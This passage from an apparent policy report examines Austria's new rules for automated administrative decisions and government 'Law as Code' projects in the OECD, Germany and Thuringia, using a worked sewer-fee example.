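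In Ms M.'s case, the town could adopt a rule that garages count as usable floor area. But under the notes, an authority could do this by internal decree, and § 18a doesn't expressly require it to publish the decree. If the town didn't publish it, Ms M. would face a settled interpretation she had never seen. The town should publish the interpretation as a separate rule, as with force majeure in the Madrid school rules.

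### How the two-week objection works

Anyone who receives an automated decision can file a written objection (*Vorstellung*) within two weeks. They must identify the decision but do not have to give reasons. The decision then lapses as if the authority had never issued it, even if it was lawful, and an official has to approve the new one. Ms M. can challenge that second decision in an administrative court.

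The right to object is an unusually strong remedy. The recipient doesn't have to find the error, prove it or explain why she wants a human to decide, and the authority can't reject her objection on the ground that the program was right. The government argues in the notes that a remedy could hardly be more effective if automation is still to save any work. If a town sends out 20,000 notices and 3% of the recipients object, officials have to make 600 new decisions.

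The remedy has two weaknesses. Ms M. needs some reason to suspect a mistake, and a letter that lists only "sewer fee: €420" doesn't give her one. If it includes "140 m² usable floor area, including garage", she can see what to question. Objecting also cancels the whole decision, including any part that helps the person. Someone who applied for €600, was awarded €400 and objected would have no award until an official decided again, and the provision on objections doesn't guarantee that the new decision will be at least as good.

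The authority has more time than Ms M. to reopen an automated decision. For two months after issuing it, the authority can cancel or change it on its own initiative, even to the person's disadvantage and without having to show an error. It can't do so while the person can still object, and it must interfere with acquired rights as little as possible. If Ms M.'s notice is dated 3 March, she can object until 17 March. From then until 3 May, only the town, as the authority, can reopen the case freely.

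If she notices the garage in April, she is too late. She can still ask the town to change the decision, but it will reject her request unless it sees its own reason to act. The town can choose to correct a decision in her favour at any time, and can also choose to fix simple writing or arithmetic mistakes.

The government describes the two-month power as an emergency brake. If a faulty program has sent out thousands of wrong notices, nobody can quickly establish which are unlawful, so the authority needs to be able to stop them all. That is a reasonable argument for the power, but it does not justify giving recipients only two weeks to object. A law could give them two months as well, though more decisions would then remain unsettled for longer.

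Different rules apply to minor penalties. An authority can automate penal orders of up to €600 and "anonymous" orders, which it addresses to somebody who can easily identify the offender, such as the owner of a speeding car. People can still object to a penal order, and an anonymous order still lapses if nobody pays within four weeks. After an objection or a lapse, an official has to run the ordinary procedure.

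### The dispute over scope

The government presents the reform as a way to relieve officials of routine work. Alexander Pröll, the state secretary for digitalisation, says it gives them more time for complex cases. He also defends a related provision that lets an authority grant a benefit without an application when it can obtain all the data it needs automatically, as Austria already does with family allowance. Ines Holzegger, a member of parliament for the governing party NEOS, adds that many public-service posts will stay vacant, so the administration needs digital help.

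While the bill was in committee, the government gave assurances about its scope. According to APA-OTS's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2026), Pröll said that only mass decisions, such as those on similar grant applications, would qualify and that individual building permits were expressly not meant. A ministry official said that AI would not weigh evidence. After the vote, the government's press release went further, calling individual building permits "expressly excluded".

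The text of § 18a contains none of these limits. It doesn't mention mass procedures, building permits or the weighing of evidence, and it excludes only the later stage in which authorities deal with appeals and reopen cases. A building permit might fail the test of suitability, because it often depends on judgements about a particular site. But the authority that wants to automate a matter may be the one that applies this test.

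The FPÖ and the Greens mainly criticise this openness. Michael Schilchegger of the FPÖ wanted parliament to name the suitable fields and exclude complex procedures such as business licensing. Süleyman Zorba of the Greens made a similar complaint in the final debate, which APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026) summarises. In *Grüne/Zorba* (2026), the Greens add that the first draft let people demand a human decision on their application and that the government removed this right. The right to file an objection only partly replaces it, because an objection comes after the program has decided.

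epicenter.works points out that Austria has about 2,092 municipalities, each of which could end up deciding which of its own local matters to automate. Many of them may have little capacity to assess a language model. The organisation also wants the law to exclude sensitive fields such as asylum and social assistance. The Austrian Bar, ÖRAK, argued in its comments on the draft that final responsibility has to lie with a human and not just with "the authority". That is more than the Constitutional Court asked for in 1987, but it would give Ms M. someone to hold to account.

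Critics and supporters of the reform broadly agree on what could be automated. epicenter.works, in an open letter to parliament, accepts fully automated decisions in clearly defined, low-risk, rule-based mass procedures, and Zorba says much could be automated without language models. The Economic Chamber, WKÖ (2026), which supports the reform, also sees its use mainly in simple, standardised mass procedures, and the government names the same kind of case. The two sides disagree over whether the statute should contain that limit, and the critics are right that its wording doesn't. An authority that wanted to use a language model for a more complex benefit would have to argue that the matter was suitable, but it wouldn't need to ask parliament.

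### Whether to exclude generative models

Veit Dengler, an independent member of parliament, wanted the law to distinguish ordinary automation from generative AI, and thought that allowing only ordinary automation would remove the dangers. The argument for excluding generative models is that they can invent facts, nobody can fully explain how they reach a result, and biases from their training may go unnoticed. epicenter.works regards these problems as inherent in current language models, so a test phase or a different supplier wouldn't remove them. It adds that § 18a's safeguards are standard precautions for any public computer system and don't show that the authority really controls the outcome.

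The argument is convincing where a model decides alone and nobody reads its letter before it goes out. The authority then has only the reasons the model generated, and the applicant can't find out what produced the decision.

It is less convincing as a ban on any use of a model. Agnes Sirkka Prammer of the Greens fears that AI can't judge whether an applicant's statements are plausible, especially as more people use AI to write their applications. That is a reason not to let a model assess evidence, but it doesn't count against having a model copy a floor area from a plan, show the applicant the number and where it came from, and leave the calculation to fixed rules. Parliament could have allowed a model to supply values that the applicant can check and required an official for any finding that needs judgement.

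### What EU law adds

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them similarly significantly. An official's involvement takes a decision outside this rule only if that involvement is meaningful, and signing drafts without reading them doesn't count. National law can allow automated decisions if it includes suitable measures to protect people's rights.

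Article 22(3) lists at least three such measures: a person can obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. It doesn't expressly refer to decisions that national law allows, so it is doubtful how far the list binds Austria. The Austrian government left that question open and designed the objection to be sufficient even if the list is fully binding. Its argument that the objection is sufficient looks sound, because an objection guarantees a new decision by an official, which a court can review in full. Stricter limits apply if the decision depends on health data or other specially protected information.

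Parlament Österreich's *Vorblatt und WFA*, the government's impact assessment, argues that the bill needs no data protection impact assessment because the risk depends on which data an authority processes. That is reasonable for a general procedural law, but it leaves the assessment until an authority chooses a matter to automate, and for sewer fees that authority could be a small town.

The EU AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk when authorities use them to decide on essential public assistance, and Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems. According to Cornelißen, the EU has postponed these duties, which now apply from 2 December 2027. An authority that starts a benefits system now should plan for both laws. Ms M.'s sewer fee isn't public assistance, so she would depend on the GDPR and the AVG instead.

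The power to stop a run and the regular sampling under § 18a may provide some human oversight. But they protect people in general, and an official who samples one notice in a hundred will probably never see Ms M.'s.

### What a person needs in order to contest a decision

None of these laws gives Ms M. a ready-made file. An authority with a good trace could put one on a single page with the notice. It should contain:

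- **The rule and its version.** The fee rule of €3 per square metre, the date from which it applies, a link to the legal text, and the version of the program that calculated her fee.
- **Every fact value with its source.** The 140 square metres, the register entry and its date, and the garage as a separate item. If a model read the value from a document, she also needs the passage it read.
- **The calculation.** 140 × €3 = €420, so that she can work out what changes if she is right about the garage.
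- **Every judgement.** The finding that a garage counts as "usable floor area", the grounds for it, and whether it applies to everyone or only to her house.
- **Who made each judgement.** The official, the office that adopted the interpretation, or the model and its version, together with the authority that answers for the result.
- **How to object.** The deadline, the address, what happens to the present decision, and who will make the next one.

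## Government programmes that publish law as executable code

The first item on Ms M.'s page is the fee rule, with the version of the program that applied it. Her town, or a company it hired, has to write that program from the text of the law. Several governments are considering whether the state should publish such programs together with its laws. Law as Code means the official publication of law in force as executable rules linked to the legal text.

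### Why everyone translates the same law

An EU regulation limits how long truck drivers may drive. Under Article 6(1), the daily driving time may not exceed nine hours, except that it may reach ten hours up to twice a week. A digital tachograph, a recorder in the vehicle, has to work out whether the driver has kept to this. Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues (2025), in *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles*, chose the article because it is short and looks simple. They wrote it in Gallina, the language of a proof assistant called Rocq. In plain words, their version reads:

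```
the driver complies if the following is true:
  if the record is a proper list of one week's daily driving times,
  then every time is at most 10 hours
       and at most two times are more than 9 hours
```

Anyone who turns this into working software has to settle questions that the article leaves open, such as the unit of time. Guintchev and colleagues use whole hours to keep the example simple, though they think minutes would suit the regulation better. The choice can change the result. If a driver drives for nine and a half hours on three days of a week, each day is over 540 minutes, so he has used three extensions and broken the rule. But if the software rounds down to whole hours, each day counts as 9 and he has used no extensions.

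Another question is which week a night shift from Sunday to Monday belongs to. If the driver has already used both extensions in the week the shift began, a program that counts a long shift in that week will report a violation, but one that counts it in the week it ended will not. Disputes over how tachographs calculate driving and rest times have reached courts in Spain, France and Germany.

Two software companies could answer these questions differently, and their customers would probably never find out. The OECD describes the same problem across public administration. Authorities, service providers and software companies each translate the law for their own systems, which duplicates work, produces inconsistent results and ties offices to particular suppliers. Schmid (2025), an official at Germany's Federal Ministry for Digital and State Modernisation (BMDS), calls this the "translation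 gap" and blames it on digitising laws only after they are finished.

A single official version of the code would make results consistent, but not necessarily correct. Suppose ten companies each have a 10% chance of misreading a clause, and each handles 100 of the 1,000 cases that depend on it. On average, 100 cases come out wrong. One official version with the same 10% chance of error also gets 100 cases wrong on average, because there is a 90% chance that all 1,000 are right and a 10% chance that all 1,000 are wrong. Any improvement in accuracy has to come from better checking, which is easier for a state when it has only one version to check.

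Separate programs also have an advantage, because a disagreement between them can reveal a mistake. A state could keep that advantage by having two teams translate the law independently and comparing their programs before publishing one.

### What the OECD proposes

In July 2026 the OECD opened a public consultation on Law as Code. It builds on the OECD's 2020 publication *Cracking the Code*, which covered the broader practice of "Rules as Code". In the consultation documents, the OECD defines Law as Code more narrowly, as state-authorised, executable versions of the law in force that remain linked to the legal text and that everyone can use as shared infrastructure. OpenTaxSolver, the free tax package, would not qualify because it encodes the law without state approval. The Dutch permit portal comes closer because it runs official decision structures for one law.

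Under the proposal, the legal text stays binding, and the code neither changes the law nor decides individual cases. The code must also show anything that requires interpretation or discretion. For example, if a law lets an office waive a late fee, a program that always charges the fee in effect removes the power to waive it. The code would have to show that power and leave its use to an official.

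The OECD also wants such code to give AI systems a stable and verifiable basis for working within the law. A model deciding on a benefit could query the official rule instead of interpreting the statute afresh. The tax experiments by Jurayj and colleagues support this for calculations, since models did much better with rules written by experts than with their own. According to the consultation, AI should also make it affordable to translate law into code and maintain it on a large scale. The results with US tax forms make this plausible, at least where the rules are already close to a calculation.

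According to SPRIND's *Law as Code*, Germany's Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation (SPRIND) initiated the consultation on Law as Code. Its three phases are to map existing projects, develop common principles and requirements, and draw up a shared reference framework. The consultation document is a proposal by people who favour the idea, and it claims that Law as Code "eliminates the translation gap". That goes too far, because somebody still has to translate the text at least once.

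### SPRIND and the missing layer

In SPRIND's account, the legislature makes general rules, authorities and courts apply them to individual cases, and someone in between has to make the law in force available. This was once done with the statute book, then with PDF files, and then with XML, a format that marks up the parts of a document. SPRIND points out that even XML only represents a document. A program can find paragraph 4 in it but can't work out whether paragraph 4 applies to someone. Law as Code would provide a state-authorised version of the law that lets a program do this.

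The agency says this would require a digital format, a way to translate laws at scale, procedures for reviewing and authorising the result, a constitutionally sound allocation of responsibility, and long-term operation. An earlier list, which the independent GovOps project reproduces, was more practical and included a binding schema for executable rules, open-source editors, AI-supported coding, a central repository and training. The newer list rightly gives more weight to the legal questions. An editor is fairly easy to build, but in Germany the states carry out most federal laws themselves, so it isn't obvious who should authorise the code their offices would run.

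OECD's *Law as Code for Procedures of Public Administration* (2025) describes a complete workflow that the Austrian Federal Chancellery built between 2022 and 2024. One tool extracted logical rules from a legal text, a second let people check the rules against the text and correct them, and a third ran them on cases. The workflow remained a proof of concept. Austria's new § 18a permits automated decisions without requiring an official version of the rules behind them.

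### How a rule map works

SPRIND has backed Rulemapping more heavily than any other method. Stephan Breidenbach, a law professor in Frankfurt an der Oder, developed it more than 20 years ago to show students how lawyers examine a case. A rule map starts with the main question and breaks it down into layers of smaller ones. Schmid shows in *Law as Code*, a set of ministry slides, that the map can connect these by requiring that all, at least one, or exactly one of the conditions in a group be met. Exceptions have their own branches.

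SPRIND's *Drag-and-Drop Law* uses the example of a building site where sand lizards live. The lizard is a protected species, so its presence normally rules out construction, but an exception may allow a project of public importance, such as a wind turbine. In a much simplified form, the map might look like this:

```
May the permit be granted?
└─ all of these:
   ├─ the building complies with planning law
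   └─ at least one of these:
      ├─ no protected species lives on the site
      └─ an exception applies   [an official decides]
```

If lizards live on the site and no exception applies, the permit is refused and the program can skip the remaining conditions. This saves a lot of work in a procedure with hundreds of conditions. It can also be unhelpful to the applicant, who might move the building away from the lizards and then receive a second refusal because of a condition the program skipped the first time. For a refusal, an office would do better to check every condition in the map and list those that failed.

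When the law changes, a lawyer can drag a branch of the map to a new place without writing code. The map is also easier to read than Prolog or Catala, which is probably its main attraction for a ministry.

Breidenbach's company, the Rulemapping Group, combines the maps with a language model. Its managing director, Till Behnke, calls this the only way in the world to get the correct answer from AI without hallucination. Nothing in the article supports that claim, and SPRIND has a financial interest in it because it invested in the company in April 2025 as part of a €12 million financing round. A fixed map stops a model from inventing a legal condition, but the model can still get the facts wrong, for example by reporting that a site survey found no lizards when it found some.

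SPRIND also praises the method for reducing "discretionary scope", which conflicts with the OECD's demand that discretion remain visible. A map can usefully remove inconsistent habits that an office has developed under a clear rule, but it changes the law if it removes a choice that the statute gives officials.

### The tender and the federal trial

The German government has moved Law as Code from concept to preparation in about a year. In February 2026 it agreed with the state of Thuringia to test laws there that drafters write in machine-readable form from the start, as Volksstimme's *Weniger Behördengänge für Bürger* reports. In the same month, Behörden Spiegel (2026) described a new federal centre that gives drafters tools and training, partly to make Law as Code possible. The federal and state digital ministers passed a resolution on Law as Code in Hamburg in May, according to *Digitale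 Verwaltung*.

In June the ministry published a tender, *Rahmenvereinbarung über die Bereitstellung einer Software sowie begleitender Unterstützungsleistungen* (BMDS, 2026), for up to three suppliers of software for use in law-making. The suppliers would also provide support, training and "legal engineering", the work of modelling the rules. The agreement runs for 48 months, with two possible six-month extensions, and is capped at €4 million. That is at most €1 million a year for all the suppliers together, which could pay for a serious experiment but not for translating German federal law into code.

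The software must be able to run on the federal government's own infrastructure, which gives the ministry some independence from its suppliers. The notice doesn't specify open-source software or an open format, though the detailed contract documents might. Without an open format, the ministry's rules could end up readable only by one company's program, which is one of the problems Law as Code should solve. The notice doesn't mention Rulemapping either, and Schmid lists other approaches the ministry wants to examine, including AI agents.

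A three-year trial involving federal, state and local authorities is due to start in early 2027. BMDS and Thuringia developed the concept, and the digital ministers have approved it. According to *Gesetze als Programmcode* (Hesse, 2026), the plans include a shared digital workspace for modelling and publishing rules, a central coordination office, and training for drafters and officials. Every state may contribute its own cases, and the results should then be available to all states. People will continue to decide cases that involve discretion.

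Three years should be long enough to see several real amendments. Updating the code for them would test the idea better than the first translation of a law, since maintenance was a large part of the trouble with the older expert systems. The trial could record how many hours each amendment takes, how many errors reviewers find before publication, and how many more emerge afterwards.

### What Thuringia's building permits show

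Since October 2025, the ReBasE project has already been combining official rules, expressed as decision logic, with AI in tests on building applications in two Thuringian districts, Greiz and Saalfeld-Rudolstadt. The ministry reports that the system has successfully checked several dozen applications, and Hesse says the federal trial will draw on this experience.

*KI für Bauanträge*, a news agency report carried by inSüdthüringen in the spring, describes such a check in more detail. It doesn't name ReBasE, but it describes a Thuringian test of AI on building applications, so it very probably refers to the same project. Steffen Schütz, the state's building minister, said the tool could read an application with all its attachments and store the data in a structured form. It could also check whether the application was complete and its details consistent, for instance whether the floor area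 on the form matched the plans. This would be useful because in many offices more than 90% of building applications arrive by post.

These reports show that the system can process real files, which are much messier than the short cases in most benchmarks, but not that it can decide whether someone may build. Checking that a file contains a fire-safety plan is far easier than judging whether the plan is good enough. The reports also don't define "successfully", which could mean that officials independently reached the same result or only that the program ran to the end.

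Even a perfect record would prove little with so few cases. A system that checked 40 applications without error could have a true error rate as high as about 7% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). To judge the project, an authority would need the number of applications, the errors for each condition, and the time officials spent with and without the tool.

One can also argue against using AI for this task at all. Critics quoted in *Wildberger will Datenschutz für KI-Einsatz in der Verwaltung schleifen*, a news article from May 2026, say that the federal digital minister is adding AI to old problems instead of putting information into machine-readable formats. A structured online application would supply the floor area as a number, so no model would have to read it from a scan. Moving to such formats is a reasonable long-term plan, but an office that receives nine out of ten applications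 on paper has to process them in the meantime, and the rules it encodes would work equally well with an online form later.

### One amendment, step by step

GovOps LaC, an independent prototype, shows how an office could keep its rules up to date. One developer built it in about 16 weeks of evenings and weekends, using benefit rules from seven countries. GovOps' *Statute meets System* states that the prototype has no connection with SPRIND or any government, and that the encoded rules are the developer's own reading of the law. The prototype's hundreds of automated tests therefore show that the software works as he intended, but they don't show whether he interpreted the law correctly.

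GovOps stores each value that its rules use, such as an age limit, as a dated record with a citation. To calculate a result, the program asks for the value by name, place and date. Suppose Ms M.'s town raises its sewer fee by 10% from the start of 2027. The records might look like this:

```
sewer fee per m²   €3.00   from 1 January 2024   Fee Order, § 4
sewer fee per m²   €3.30   from 1 January 2027   Amending Order, § 1
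```

A language model can draft the second line from the text of the amendment, but the line takes effect only after two people approve it. GovOps doesn't specify who. In a town, it would make sense for a lawyer to compare the record with the amending order and for someone from the fee office to check the results by running the new program on a copy of the building register. Every fee for 2027 should be exactly 10% higher than before and every fee for 2026 should be unchanged, so any other result points to an error.

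Most amendments require more than changing a number. If the town also decides that garages no longer count as usable floor area, the rule needs a new condition, and the register has to list each house's garage area separately. With both amendments, Ms M.'s fee falls from €420 in 2026 to 120 × €3.30 = €396 in 2027.

Suppose she receives her notice for 2026 in February 2027 and objects, and an official makes the new decision in April. The program can apply either version of the rule. It charges her €396 if it uses the date of the decision and €420 if it uses the year the fee covers. A fee for 2026 would normally follow the rule for 2026, however late the official decides. But a building permit may depend on the law in force on the day of the decision, and an amendment can include a transitional provision that changes either result. The code should therefore state which date governs in a separate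 rule with its own citation. If the choice is left to the software's default, a delay in the office could change what people owe.

Corrections need a further date. If the council had actually set the fee at €3.20 and both reviewers missed it, the town should keep the wrong value on record and add the date of the correction, much as de Martim's database of Brazilian law does. Otherwise nobody could reproduce the notices the town had already sent.

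GovOps applies the same dating and approval to the prompts it gives its language model. This is sensible because if someone rewords the instruction for reading floor plans, the model might start including cellars, and Ms M.'s fee could rise without any change in the law.

### When the code and the text disagree

Official code will contain a mistake sooner or later, and the Gallina version of the driving rule shows how easily this can happen. It applies the limits only if the record is a proper list of one week's driving times. In logic, an "if … then" statement counts as true whenever the "if" part is false. So if the record is damaged or contains an extra entry, and no other part of the program rejects it first, the code classes the driver as compliant, even if he broke the law by driving 15 hours every day. A proof that the software matches its specification wouldn't reveal this mistake,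 because it is in the specification.

Guintchev and colleagues compare ordinary and formal language under five legal principles, without taking a side. One is the duty to give reasons, and the others are:

- **Legality:** authorities must act on the basis of the law.
- **Legal certainty:** people must be able to foresee the legal consequences of what they do.
- **Prohibition of arbitrariness:** authorities must not decide without a sufficient basis or treat people unequally without justification.
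- **Clarity:** ordinary people must be able to understand the rules and decisions.

Legality and clarity favour the text. The legislature debated and adopted Article 6(1), but nobody voted to exempt drivers with damaged records. Drivers can also read the article, though very few can read Gallina. Legal certainty favours the text less clearly, because ambiguous wording leads programmers to different interpretations and the law then applies unevenly. A haulage company that plans its routes with the official program can foresee the result exactly, but a court could still reject the program's interpretation and fine the company for relying on it.

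The best answer is probably to treat the text as authoritative but protect people who relied on the code. The principle of legitimate expectations partly supports this. Guintchev and colleagues explain that it requires authorities to respect their own earlier practice and promises or justify a change. The company would have to change its routes but wouldn't be fined for its past ones. Someone whom the code had wrongly refused a benefit would receive it, and someone whom it had wrongly paid could keep money they had accepted in good faith. This could be expensive, but it would give the state a good reason to check its code carefully.

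As with a coded definition of force majeure, though, the legal text prevails over the code only for people who go to court. The code's official status also makes it harder for a caseworker to question the result. SPRIND writes that the state would determine "with binding effect how our law is to be understood" in digital form, which is difficult to reconcile with the OECD's assurance that the code doesn't affect interpretation.

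German ministries issue administrative guidelines that interpret statutes and bind officials but not courts. As a compromise, official code could have the same status. A driver could then ask a court to reject the ministry's reading of the Sunday shift, but the state would have to stop claiming that the code is neutral.

A legislature could also enact the text and the code together and treat them as equally authoritative. EU regulations already exist in 24 languages, all with equal status, and when two versions differ, the Court of Justice looks at the purpose of the rule. But unlike a human reader, a program can't notice that one version makes no sense and consult another, and it may decide thousands of cases before a court compares the versions.

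It would be better to find the disagreement before the law is passed. Schmid sees rule maps as a tool for drafters as well as the offices that carry out the law. If the drafters of Article 6(1) had mapped it, they would have had to place the Sunday shift in one week or the other, and they could have added the answer to the article. This would work best for new, precise rules, but it would not help with existing law or with terms that legislators leave open on purpose.

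Some mistakes will still get through, but their effects are easier to trace with official code than with a paper guideline. When a court rejects an interpretation in a guideline, the authority usually has no quick way to find everyone it affected. With code and stored traces, it can correct the rule, rerun the old cases and list every decision that changes. The law should require authorities to do this and to contact the people concerned, because otherwise the correction would help only those who had sued.
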